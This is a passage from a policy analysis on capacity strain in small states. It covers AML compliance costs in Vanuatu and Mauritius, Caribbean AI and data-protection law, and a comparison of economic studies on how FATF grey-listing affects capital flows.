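A government may fail to apply a rule because it lacks skilled people, money or interest. Outsiders can easily confuse these causes, and the remedies differ. Around 2000, Nauru had little wish to close the shell banks that paid it licence fees, and more staff would not have changed that. Rich small jurisdictions are the best place to study capacity strain on its own, since they are not short of money.

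Guernsey, a Channel Island with a large finance industry and some 64,000 people, passed on all 40 Recommendations in its latest evaluation but earned good ratings on only six of the eleven effectiveness outcomes, according to Mondaq's *The Guernsey Moneyval Report*. It had not finished hiring for a planned expansion of its financial-crime bureau, and its authorities had referred few cases for possible prosecution. The overall result is respectable, so wealth clearly helps, but it did not ensure that Guernsey had enough experienced investigators on schedule.

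The Cayman Islands are preparing for their own evaluation in 2027. The government opened an office in 2025 just to coordinate its work against illicit finance, according to Cayman Compass' *Entire government preparing for financial evaluation*. Its delegation to a recent CFATF meeting came from eight public bodies, including customs, the companies registry and the prosecutors' office. A large country also sends several agencies to such meetings, but its customs service can spare staff more easily.

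Laws also go unused in large countries. In Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people, legal provisions that bear on AI often go unused because agencies lack the will, the resources or the technical knowledge, according to people interviewed for *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026). When a small state leaves a law unused, its size may therefore not be the reason.

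### What the financial rules cost

Sharman and Percy Mistry did the most detailed accounting of costs and benefits in *Considering the Consequences* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2008). Local consultants surveyed regulators and firms in Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu about the new international rules on money laundering and tax. Sharman and Mistry found that the costs exceeded any benefits they could identify in all three countries, but warned that the result was not definitive and that the three might not be typical.

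The clearest figures come from Vanuatu, a Pacific state that then had about 200,000 people. The study's chapter on the country, *Incremental Costs and Benefits of Enhancing the IFS Regulatory Regime in Vanuatu*, compares the cost of regulating the offshore finance sector with the revenue it brought in.

| | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of regulation | 13.4 | 25.8 | 65 | 67 |
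| Revenue from the sector | 421.9 | 319.5 | 230.3 | 214.3 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 3.2% | 8.1% | 28.2% | 31.3% |

The 2005 cost was about US$580,000 at the mid-2004 exchange rate. Costs rose fivefold (fourfold in the book's summary) and revenue halved, which explains the tenfold rise in the last row. Registrations of offshore banks and companies also fell, and Vanuatu's regulators attributed the fall to the new rules.

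The share in the last row overstates the burden on Vanuatu's own budget. According to the chapter's itemised entries, foreign donors paid for most of the roughly 26 million vatu spent in 2005 on technical and legal advisers for the Vanuatu Financial Services Commission. Excluding this spending, the share falls to about 19%. However, the yearly totals seem to omit 47 million vatu that the commission took from its reserves to renovate and extend its building for the extra staff.

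Vanuatu's financial intelligence unit started with two people from the State Law Office working part-time. It hired its first full-time employee in 2004, and donors supplied most of its computers. The IMF had recommended a one-person unit, but an assessment team that visited in March 2006 judged one person inadequate and wanted at least two more, according to the study's closing chapter, *Case Study Synthesis, Conclusions and Future Directions*. Two more salaries would be a trivial expense for a large country, but Vanuatu also had to find people who could read a bank's transaction records and would choose to work for the government over a bank.

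By contrast, Sharman and Mistry thought that Mauritius, with about 1.2 million people, had overstaffed its financial intelligence unit. The unit had 27 full-time staff and received an average of 70 reports of suspicious transactions a year in 2004 and 2005, fewer than three per employee. Mauritius evidently could find the people, which doesn't fit a simple account of capacity strain. It may have built a larger unit than it needed because it feared being blacklisted, which Sharman and Mistry identify as the main reason all three countries adopted the standards.

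Budgets do not show the full burden of compliance. Agencies in Mauritius and Barbados moved existing staff onto compliance or paid them overtime, and regulators rarely tried to value the work those people had left undone. An official who spends the year checking banks' customer files cannot spend that time checking whether the banks have enough capital, and a shortage of capital is probably the greater danger for most residents.

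Foreign donors covered part of the cost, mainly for drafting laws and training officials, and much less for salaries and offices. Once a law is drafted, the government has to pay officials every year to apply it.

Marston (2022), in *IMF Engagement on Financial Sector Issues in Small Developing States*, reviewed the Fund's work with 34 such states from 2010 to 2020 for its evaluation office. Governments took up the IMF's advice on supervision, including anti-money-laundering supervision, but its efforts to help develop deeper and more useful financial systems had less effect. Small administrations may have assigned their few staff to the work outsiders were watching. Marston's own partial explanation is that the IMF and the World Bank had not settled which of them should help with financial development.

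### Laws that officials seldom use

If outsiders pay for drafting laws but not for staff, some countries will end up with good laws and few people to apply them. Superficial compliance, where a country passes the required laws but makes little use of them, is fairly easy to spot because FATF grades technical compliance and effectiveness separately.

Montserrat, a British territory with fewer than 5,000 people, is CFATF's smallest member. It was compliant or largely compliant with 34 of the 40 Recommendations, according to the Government of Montserrat's *Montserrat Excels in the Fourth Round Mutual Evaluation* (2025). The assessors rated its effectiveness as substantial on two of the eleven outcomes, moderate on seven and low on two. The government is understandably proud of these results and expects them to keep Montserrat off both FATF lists. Its announcement thanks 17 people by name, including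 the governor, the attorney general, the police commissioner and the head of customs. Together they probably make up a good part of Montserrat's senior officials.

Belize's 2025 evaluation shows a similar gap. Its laws had improved greatly since 2011, but Global Financial Integrity's *Belize's Fourth Round Mutual Evaluation* lists continuing weaknesses in supervision, prosecutions and the use of financial intelligence. In the British Virgin Islands, the junior minister's claim about the 40 Recommendations is fair if "largely compliant" ratings count. CFATF upgraded four remaining grades in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *The CFATF recognises the significant progress that the BVI has made*. The territory was still on the grey list a year later.

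Large countries also tend to do better on laws than on results, so the gap alone does not measure the effect of being small. Rules may just be easier to write than to enforce.

*Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) argues that FATF listing occasionally produces a "stigma paradox", in which the government does just enough to get its name removed instead of being shamed into real reform, as the usual theory holds. A listing hurts immediately, while a working system of investigations takes years to build, so a finance minister will naturally begin with whatever FATF can approve soonest. Much of the outside pressure also ends once the country is off the list.

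The evidence supports little more than "occasionally". Montserrat and Belize show the gap without being on the grey list, although the threat of a listing may have been enough to produce it. FATF also visits countries before delisting them, which makes the shortcut harder to take. A government with four investigators and many Recommendations to meet would end up with unused laws even if it fully intended to enforce them.

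*A difficult balancing act*, a study of Samoa, combines the two explanations. Small island states fear the blacklist and have few officials to spare, so they adopt what it calls "an expensive form of AML-CFT window-dressing". Even a system that catches few criminals takes officials away from other work, and Samoa's other priorities include keeping remittances from relatives abroad affordable.

*Effective AML Strategy* (2021), a guest post on an anti-corruption blog, offers a more hopeful view. It argues that the 40 Recommendations are a good foundation and that a small state needs only to be reasonably good at combating money laundering, because launderers can choose from many large countries and will avoid a small one that makes trouble for them. Nicholls (2025), in *Balancing anti-money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing (AML/CFT/CFP) compliance*, likewise presents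 Belize and Mauritius as small states that built robust frameworks despite scarce resources. The evaluation of Belize supports this claim about its framework. The fifth round of evaluations will give a clearer picture of whether practice catches up.

### Caribbean law on AI and data

There is much less to inspect for AI. When the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026) appeared in July, none of the fifteen full members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the main regional bloc, had a binding national AI law or an adopted stand-alone AI strategy. The task force, which included more than 35 people from governments, universities, companies and civil society, found that Jamaica had published a policy direction, Trinidad and Tobago had created a ministry with AI in its portfolio, and The Bahamas was drafting a strategy. It found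 no strategy in progress for most other members.

Data-protection law is further along and is probably a better guide to what would happen to an AI statute. A data-protection authority handles complaints about automated systems, inspects firms and has to understand software, which is much of what an AI regulator would do. Eleven of the fifteen members have passed a data-protection law, but the task force's country-by-country survey shows that few have fully implemented one.

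| Position of the data-protection law | CARICOM members |
|---|---|
| In force, with a regulator in place | The Bahamas, Barbados, Jamaica |
| Passed, but only partly in force or without a working enforcement body | Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Grenada, Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Passed; the survey gives no further detail on enforcement | Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia |
| Passed in 2003 but never brought into force | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
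| Draft only | Suriname |
| No national law | Dominica, Haiti, Montserrat |

No international body blacklists countries for weak privacy law, yet several Caribbean parliaments passed privacy statutes and then left them idle. Evidently, superficial compliance can occur without a list like FATF's. It can also occur when countries copy others' laws and then lack the money, people or interest to apply them.

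Size alone does not explain the table either. Trinidad and Tobago has roughly five times as many people as Barbados and passed its law eight years earlier, but Barbados has a commissioner and Trinidad and Tobago has no functioning regulator. Barbados must have cared more, or organised itself better. This comparison counts against any strong claim that strain should always put the smallest states last, but it fits a weaker claim that a small government can run a few such institutions well and has to choose which.

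Even a working authority may be very small. Mohamed Shareef, in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, estimates that data-protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, is drawing on experience there rather than a published count. If the estimate is about right, such an authority could lose between a fifth and all of its technical staff when one engineer leaves.

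The task force warns against "copy-paste governance". A small state that adopts a large state's framework also adopts the assumptions behind it, such as a big enough economy, money to spend and many institutions able to supervise technology. The result would match international principles but be unworkable. This is a prediction, since no CARICOM member has yet copied the AI Act into law, but the privacy statutes give it considerable support.

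### What a readiness rank can measure

The task force also reports how CARICOM members rank in the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights. The 2025 edition ranks 195 countries. Jamaica is the highest CARICOM member at 93rd, followed by Trinidad and Tobago at 122nd and The Bahamas at 126th. Haiti is the lowest at 189th, and Montserrat is not ranked.

An index like this can show whether a government has published a strategy, how many people are online and how large the local technology industry is. A country that scores low on all of these would probably struggle. The breakdown is more useful than the overall rank. In the 2023 edition, sixteen Caribbean countries averaged about 51 out of 100 for data and infrastructure but only 33 for government and 28 for the technology sector, so more fibre-optic cable would not have fixed their weakest areas.

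The index cannot show whether anyone would investigate a complaint. Barbados ranks 162nd, forty places below Trinidad and Tobago, even though Barbados has a modern privacy law in force and a commissioner to apply it, while Trinidad and Tobago's law has no working regulator. A rank also cannot distinguish a government that is short of staff from one that is uninterested.

Published documents seem to affect the scores a lot. In 2023 every Caribbean country except the Dominican Republic scored zero for "vision", which depends on having a national AI strategy or something similar. A government could raise that score by publishing a strategy without carrying it out, much as it can improve its FATF technical compliance rating by passing a law. The task force links Jamaica's 29-place rise in one year to its progress towards a published policy.

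The rankings are also unstable. Saint Kitts and Nevis had the second-highest score among ranked CARICOM members in the 2024 edition but was tenth of fourteen a year later. Its civil service is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The index is reasonable evidence that Caribbean governments have done little about AI so far, but it is a poor guide to which of them could enforce a rule.

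### The Cayman approach

Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of a Cayman Islands government taskforce on digital transformation, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the gloomy conclusion, calling a separate AI regulator "illogical at our scale". The Cayman government is instead looking to give the work to existing bodies. The financial regulator is used to judging risk, and the Office of the Ombudsman already deals with cross-border compliance. These bodies would need training in AI, but Cayman would lower F in the formula because it would not have to pay for another agency head, building or founding statute.

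Larger countries also mostly assign AI to existing bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Four in five existed before they took on AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. So a small state that gives AI to its financial regulator is following common practice, and most governments would choose a better arrangement than the ten-person unit.

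Small governments may also decide faster. Deasey-Weinstein points out that in Cayman everyone who matters can meet in one room, and that the government can try out an approach and revise it within months. This is an advantage when technology changes so quickly that a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect. But speed helps most with choosing a policy. Someone still has to read a bank's documentation for its credit-scoring system and judge whether the tests were any good, and that takes about as long in a small administration as in a large one.

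The approach also depends on having capable bodies to build on. Cayman has an established financial regulator, the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority, but Dominica has no data-protection authority to train, and the privacy law in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has been pending for more than twenty years. Existing bodies are also already busy. The Monetary Authority was among the eight that sent officials to CFATF's meeting. If it takes on AI before the 2027 evaluation, AI work and the evaluation will compete for some of the same people, much as new compliance work displaced other supervision in Mauritius and Barbados.

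### Europe's missed deadlines

Deasey-Weinstein also argues from the EU's own record, though this evidence could support either side. Many EU members missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that the AI Act requires, and only eight of the 27 had named a single point of contact. If a bloc that includes France and Germany struggles with its own law, small size may not be the difficulty.

Large states can also be late in making appointments for reasons other than a shortage of staff, such as two ministries competing for the job or regional governments in a federal system expecting a say. If strain were the main cause, Malta and Luxembourg should have lagged behind France and Germany. The total of eight cannot be used to check this because it does not show which members were late.

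The consequences of falling behind differ by size, or at least by power. When EU governments fell behind, EU lawmakers moved the main high-risk deadlines. Haiti could not do the same with its overdue FATF plan. A small state could likewise postpone an AI law it had adopted of its own accord, but not a deadline that someone else had set.

### Does a small state need an AI regulator?

The AI Act puts its duties on firms, so small states have so far faced no outside demand to build new institutions for AI. That kind of demand was the main cause of strain in Vanuatu. A small state can choose not to set up the ten-person unit without breaking any European rule.

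A small government may still want some of what such a unit would do. When the Bridgetown hospital uses an American model to sort patients, only Barbadian institutions can protect them. Governments also buy AI for themselves, and someone has to check what the supplier is offering. But these needs are domestic, so a government can meet them in the order and at the pace it can manage. A health ministry, for example, could start with one person who knows enough to refuse a bad contract.

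Most of the cost of the foreign rule moves to companies, and part of it is fixed for them too, whatever their size. If meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties costs a firm €100,000 (an invented figure), that is 2% of annual turnover for a company that takes in €5 million and 0.02% for one that takes in €500 million.

The compliance burden fell unevenly in the three financial centres that Sharman and Mistry studied. In Vanuatu, two of the three commercial banks were connected to large Australian banks and had already adopted international customer checks, so the new rules cost them little. At local law firms, senior partners often did the compliance work themselves. In Mauritius, 75% of the companies that set up and manage offshore businesses for clients had to increase their staff substantially, compared with 47% of banks. Those management companies spent more than US$27 million on the new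 requirements from 2002 to 2005, while their combined net profits were about US$17 million. In Barbados, more than a quarter of such firms told the researchers that they were thinking of leaving the business. Firms have an incentive to complain about regulation in surveys, so this last figure is better evidence of discontent than of how many firms would leave. The contrast between Vanuatu's Australian-linked banks and its local law firms is less easily explained by that incentive.

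A call centre in Kingston that belongs to a multinational group will probably receive its AI procedures from head office, as those banks did. An independent competitor has to work out for itself whether it is a provider or a deployer, and then pay a lawyer in Europe to check the answer. A small government could save its firms this money at little cost to itself, because a single official who understood the Act well could answer the question for every exporter in the country.

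## What grey-listing does to money flows

Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu paid for new regulators mainly because they feared being listed, which makes sense only if a listing costs a country money. A grey-listing carries no penalty of its own, so any loss must come from banks and investors that do less business there, either by choice or because national laws such as Britain's make it too laborious. If enough of them pull back, the result is market exclusion, even though no law requires it.

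Economists disagree about whether grey-listing reduces the money coming into a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP when FATF grey-lists a country. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), written at the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6%. Several other studies found little or no effect. The lower estimate is easier to believe, but hardly any of the evidence comes from Caribbean small states.

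### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The obvious test, comparing a country's inflows before and after its listing, can be badly misleading. For example, FATF grey-listed Greece in February 2010, just as its debt crisis was taking hold, and foreign money left the country that year for reasons that had little to do with money laundering. The comparison would attribute all of that outflow to the listing.

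Most cases are less dramatic, but all share the same difficulty. FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions deter investors even without a listing. Comparing listed countries with unlisted ones doesn't help much, because the two groups already differed before the listing. Listings also come in batches. Kida and Paetzold's table of listing dates shows 23 countries joining the list in that same month, February 2010, when the world was coming out of a financial crisis.

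Attentive banks may also cut back before a country is listed. At least 27 weeks pass between the assessors' visit and the plenary that discusses their report, and the country then has a year's grace before a listing. If banks cut back during that time, inflows are already low when the listing is published, so the drop at publication understates the damage.

A small drop could also mean that banks learned nothing new from the listing. Maslen (2023), in *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, relays the argument that investors had already allowed for weak controls when they decided how much to put into a country. If so, the country loses money because of its weak controls, whether or not it is listed.

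Even the direction of the effect is uncertain in advance. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres, capital flows and blacklisting* points out that a listing might attract money from clients who want light regulation, or that banks might base their decisions on other things.

### The studies that found little

Robert Kudrle's 2009 study looked at 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007, using each one's share of the banking business that offshore centres report to the Bank for International Settlements. It found that listing had little systematic effect, with business shrinking in some havens after a listing and growing in others.

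Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) used yearly data on 126 countries, 29 of them listed at some point between 2000 and 2015. They found no consistent effect on net bank flows. Outflows rose by about 23% a year while a country was on the list, but inflows did not change significantly. The yearly data are a serious limitation, because if inflows fall for two quarters and recover in the next two, the annual total may hardly change.

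Mariani and Nel's 2022 study of South Africa's prospects, as summarised by Maslen, found no evidence that capital flows had contracted in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after they were grey-listed.

Two early studies are easy to confuse because their authors have nearly the same names. Kida and Paetzold and Lagarda and Verastegui both cite a 2014 paper by Farias and de Almeida, but their reference lists show that they mean different papers. Kida and Paetzold describe theirs as finding that listing cut foreign direct investment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP in Latin America and the Caribbean, while Lagarda and Verastegui describe theirs as finding almost no reaction in stock markets and exchange rates. The investment paper, *Does Saying 'Yes' to Capital Inflows Necessarily Mean Good Business?* (Farias and Almeida 2014), covers 36 Latin American and Caribbean jurisdictions. It found that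 places with poor anti-money-laundering ratings, blacklistings and worse corruption indicators had less investment, less foreign direct investment and smaller credit markets relative to GDP. This is evidence that a bad institutional record reduces investment and credit, but it is weaker evidence about the list itself, because blacklisting is only one of several signs of a bad record in the analysis.

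### Fewer payments arrive

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses data from SWIFT, the messaging network, on the monthly number of customer payments between every pair of countries on the network from January 2004 to August 2014. It compares each country's payment traffic while it was on the grey list with its traffic at other times, controlling for the country's long-run trend and for worldwide changes each month.

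Listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, but the number they sent did not change consistently. Collin and colleagues attribute the fall to banks' costs. They cite a British bank that said enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of maintaining a correspondent account, which would otherwise be at most about £2,400 a year. With costs that high, a bank that takes a listing seriously has good reason to turn some payments away, even if nobody has told it to.

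The decline was more likely in payments from countries whose own controls were weak. Before doing the analysis, Collin and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that payments from strictly regulated countries would fall most if banks were mainly afraid of strict regulators. Part of the reason for the mismatch may be that many payments pass through a third country. The data show each leg separately, so a payment from Nairobi to California through London looks like one from Kenya to Britain and another from Britain to the United States.

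The counts also leave out the value of each payment. If banks mostly turned away small transfers, a country could lose a tenth of its payments but very little money. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence that the fall in payments affected trade, which suggests that importers and exporters mostly still found ways to pay and be paid.

### Morse's estimate and what happened to it

Julia Morse, whose account of market enforcement appears above, estimated the effect on banks in a 2019 article. She used cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what a country's banks owe to lenders and depositors abroad, for 2010 to 2015. Listing went with a fall usually reported as 15 to 16%. (The coefficient is −0.157 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to 14.5%.)

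Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis and found that the result depended heavily on which countries were included. Morse had collected data on 47 listed countries, but the statistical model also used inflation, debt, interest rates and other figures, and it dropped every quarter in which any of these was missing. That left ten listed countries. Some of the ten had no remaining quarters off the list to compare with their listed quarters.

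Case-Ruchala and Nance then removed the extra variables. With the same ten countries, the result barely changed, at −0.148. When they included all 47 countries, it shrank to −0.029, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This seriously weakens the original estimate, but it doesn't prove that listing has no effect. The larger sample's margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 6%. The larger sample also has no controls for each country's economic condition, which made no difference in ten countries but might in 47. Case-Ruchala and Nance ran a second test on foreign holdings of shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly, and again found no significant effect. But the margin of error in the full-sample version of that test is wide enough to include anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a sixth.

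Case-Ruchala and Nance's interviews raise a different doubt. People who build and use banks' screening systems talked mostly about lists of individuals and their associates. They saw a list of whole countries as one crude signal among many. Lagarda and Verastegui argue instead that banks' software sorts countries into risk categories and updates them when FATF publishes, so payments that used to go through automatically start going to staff for review. Neither side has much direct evidence. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe their interviews as preliminary, and Lagarda and Verastegui infer the mechanism mainly from the timing of the drop.

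If the effect is small, governments' fear of the list needs another explanation. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were critical because countries feared financial harm. When asked for an example, the official said, "It's simply believed." Morse found that listed governments pass laws against terrorist financing sooner, and that finding held up in the replication. Belief alone could produce it, because a finance minister who expects to lose money will act before finding out whether the money would have left.

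### Letting a computer choose the controls

Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 emerging and developing economies (including a few richer ones, such as Iceland and Singapore). They counted a country as affected from three quarters before its listing to three quarters after, to include the responses of banks and investors who acted early or late.

To isolate the effect of grey-listing, a researcher has to hold constant the other things that move money, such as American interest rates or a falling credit rating. There are dozens of candidates, and the choice of which to include can change the answer. Kida and Paetzold started with 37 basic variables and expanded them to 2,842 by squaring them, taking changes over time and combining them. They then used lasso, a technique that fits a model with a penalty for every variable it uses, so it keeps only those that noticeably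 improve the fit.

The study selected variables in two runs, first those that predict capital inflows and then those that predict listing. An ordinary regression then used all the variables picked in either run. The second run matters because leaving out a variable strongly tied to listing can distort the result, even if its link to inflows is too weak for it to be picked in the first run.

Total inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with fairly similar falls in direct investment (3.0%), shares and bonds (2.9%) and other flows such as bank loans and trade credit (3.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the total, 4.6 to 10.5%, describes only how uncertain the average is. Individual countries could vary much more, although Kida and Paetzold take the interval to mean that most listed countries lose an amount in that range.

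Lasso can select only from the variables it is given. Kida and Paetzold lagged all their domestic variables by a year, because a listing might itself affect a country's reserves or credit rating. This precaution is sensible, but it means the controls for Greece in early 2010 describe Greece in early 2009, before the debt crisis. Greece is in their sample for at least some of the calculations. Listed quarters made up only about 0.7% of the data, so a few such cases could affect the estimate. The estimate stayed between 6.3% and 7.5% when Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the data in several ways, but rebalancing cannot remove the effect of a crisis that happened at the same time as a listing.

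### Looking for a jump on the publication date

Lagarda and Verastegui had data on more listings, covering 45 listed countries out of 86 from 2000 to 2024, and a separate set of interbank payment data for 2010 to 2017. They repeated the lasso approach and estimated that banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 2.6%.

They then used a second method, double debiased machine learning, which makes weaker assumptions than lasso. Lasso fits straight-line relationships unless the researcher adds curves by hand. The second method uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can fit curves and combinations of factors automatically. One forest predicts a country's inflows from its economic circumstances, and another predicts whether it will be near a listing. The method then checks whether inflows are lower than predicted when listing is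 more likely than predicted. To keep the forests from memorising the data, it predicts each group of countries using forests trained on the others. The estimates were 1.8% for banking and 2.3% for capital inflows.

The third method, a regression discontinuity in time, uses only the four quarters on either side of a listing. It fits one trend line up to the publication date and another after it, then measures the gap between them. Slow changes, such as a gradual loss of confidence in a government, should alter the trend without creating a gap at that date. By this measure, banking inflows dropped by 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43%. As a check, Lagarda and Verastegui repeated the test 500 times with the listings moved to other dates on which FATF had issued statements, and found gaps close to zero.

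This is the best evidence that grey-listing itself affects money flows. However, the method counts a country as listed for the whole quarter, so a June listing is treated as if it began at the start of April. The design also cannot rule out that a sudden event like the Greek crisis explains the change in any single country, though it would take several such events to produce the average effect.

A gap measured at publication misses any earlier changes. When Lagarda and Verastegui aligned the data with the first public announcement instead, the drops were somewhat larger, at 1.55% for banking and 1.60% for capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold also saw signs that money started leaving listed countries a few quarters before the announcement, perhaps because residents knew about the problems before foreigners did. Their estimate rises from 4.8% when they count one quarter on each side to 8.2% when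 they count four. A wider window includes more early reactions but also more unrelated events.

### What the estimates mean for a $2 billion economy

Suppose a country has a quarterly GDP of $500 million, about the size of Antigua and Barbuda's economy. Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies that $38 million less money comes in each quarter around the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui's range implies a drop of $6.5 million to $13 million. If the country normally attracts $75 million a quarter (an invented figure), it would lose about half of that under the first estimate and 9% to 17% under the second.

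Lagarda and Verastegui's machine-learning estimate of the loss in capital inflows is 2.3% of GDP per quarter but only 0.5% per year, because the yearly figure spreads the loss over all the years in the data, including those when the countries were off the list. If the effect lasted for a whole year of listing, the country in the example would lose about $45 million, or 2.3% of its annual GDP, rather than the $10 million calculated from the yearly figure.

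| Study | Coverage | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and co-authors | 126 countries, 29 listed, 2000–2015 | Bank flows, yearly | No consistent effect on inflows |
| Collin and colleagues | Countries on SWIFT, 2004–2014 | Number of payments | 7–10% fewer received |
| Morse | 49 countries, 10 listed, 2010–2015 | Banks' foreign liabilities | Down about 15% |
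| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Same data, all 47 listed countries | Banks' foreign liabilities | No significant effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 economies, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 listed, 2000–2024 | Capital and banking inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Morse's 15% is a share of everything banks owe abroad, while Kida and Paetzold's 7.6% is a share of GDP, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

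Timing probably explains more. In Kida and Paetzold's data, inflows fall sharply at the listing and then recover within a few quarters. A study that covers only those quarters will find a large effect. One that compares all of a country's years on the list with its years off it, as Case-Ruchala and Nance do, will average the dip with the recovery and may find nothing. Their measure is also a stock of debts built up over years, which a few bad quarters would barely change. The studies that find an effect and those that find none could therefore both be right if a listing causes a fairly short shock.

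That doesn't explain the gap between the two largest recent studies, which both look at the quarters around a listing. Kida and Paetzold studied mostly poorer countries, but when Lagarda and Verastegui looked at emerging and developing economies alone, capital inflows still fell by only 2.5%. Both studies also count FATF's early lists of "non-cooperative" countries (2000 to 2006) as grey-listing. Those lists were more confrontational, and another study that Maslen summarises found stronger reactions to them, so including them may inflate both estimates.

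The smaller estimate deserves more weight because it rests on more listings, accounts for shocks in each quarter rather than only each year, and is supported by similar results from three methods with different weaknesses. Kida and Paetzold's own comparison also casts doubt on their larger estimate, since only a quarter of emerging economies had a bigger quarterly fall in inflows during the global financial crisis. A typical grey-listing seems unlikely to reduce inflows that much, since it doesn't require banks to take any specific action.

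The two studies also differ on outflows. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows fell by about 3% of GDP at the time of listing, which would offset part of the lost inflow. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital outflows rose, which would add to the loss, but their results for banking outflows change sign depending on the method.

On these numbers, more than nine in ten payments still arrive after a grey-listing, so "exclusion" is too strong a word for its average effect. But the average doesn't show how the losses are spread. A 10% fall could mean that every bank in the country loses a few payments, or that one bank in ten loses all of them.

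### Whether the money comes back

Lagarda and Verastegui applied the same test to the dates when countries left the list. Banking inflows rose by about 0.76% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 0.86%, so they conclude that delisting restores only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows. In the example, capital inflows would fall by $7.2 million a quarter at the listing and recover by $4.3 million at the delisting, leaving them $2.9 million a quarter below their original level. They suggest that banks end relationships faster than they rebuild them.

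This is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Within the margin of error, the rebound in capital inflows could be anything from a small fraction of the original fall to all of it, and there may have been no rebound in banking inflows at all. When Lagarda and Verastegui left out countries that FATF had listed more than once, they had only 15 delistings for banking inflows and 21 for capital inflows.

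Banks may anticipate delisting, which makes the result even harder to interpret. FATF makes its "initial determination" some months before delisting. If banks return at that point, the jump at delisting would be small even if the country eventually recovered everything. The quick recovery that Kida and Paetzold found also fits poorly with lasting damage. A few years of data on individual banks' accounts would settle the matter better than another study of national totals.

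### How many Caribbean small states are in the data

FATF put nine small Caribbean states on one of its lists between 2000 and 2017: Antigua and Barbuda, The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago. Only Trinidad and Tobago is in Kida and Paetzold's sample, and it is missing from some of the calculations. Kida and Paetzold estimated its quarterly GDP from industrial production. The sample also includes Jamaica and the Dominican Republic, as countries that FATF did not list in that period.

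In their appendix, Lagarda and Verastegui name 13 Caribbean jurisdictions that have been on a list, but they don't say which of these are among the 45 listed countries in their main estimates. Ten of the 13 are small states, and the other three are Cuba, Haiti and Jamaica. The paper's banking data cover 204 places, but only from late 2010 to September 2017. During that period, FATF added just one Caribbean small state, Guyana.

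The gap exists mostly because these methods need quarterly GDP, which many small islands' statistics offices don't publish. This is capacity strain of a sort, and it means economists have the most trouble measuring the experience of the countries with the most reason to worry about a listing.

Better data might not have helped much in the most recent cases. FATF listed Barbados and Jamaica in February 2020, a month before the pandemic shut down their tourism. No statistical method could reliably separate the effects of the listing from those of the pandemic.

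The effect on a small Caribbean economy could well be larger than average. In Lagarda and Verastegui's machine-learning estimates, banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and 0.9% in advanced ones, and fell more in countries that trade a lot, as most Caribbean islands do. But the samples closest to the region, Kudrle's tax havens and Farias and Almeida's 36 jurisdictions, gave some of the smallest estimates, though from an earlier period. A percentage of GDP is also a poor measure of the effect in a place like Cayman, where the money passing through is many times the size of the local economy.

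A finance ministry in the region can reasonably expect a listing to reduce inflows somewhat, but it has no sound basis for budgeting for a drop of 7.6%, or even 2%.

### Money the data miss

All these studies measure money that moves through banks or appears in official statistics. If a bank refuses a transfer, the sender may use a money-transfer shop, give cash to a relative who is flying home, or send stablecoins (digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency, usually the dollar). Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that their data would record this as a loss even if the money still arrived.

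Kida and Paetzold made a rough check of whether inflows had really fallen or had only gone unrecorded. They used "net errors and omissions", the balancing item that statisticians add when a country's recorded inflows and outflows don't match, because unrecorded money tends to end up there. This item rose slightly around a listing, but by much less than recorded inflows fell, so they concluded that most of the decline was genuine. Their data stop in 2017, when stablecoins were still tiny. Nobody has repeated the check for later years, and moving dollars without a bank has become much easier since then.

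## Why correspondent banks withdrew and what followed

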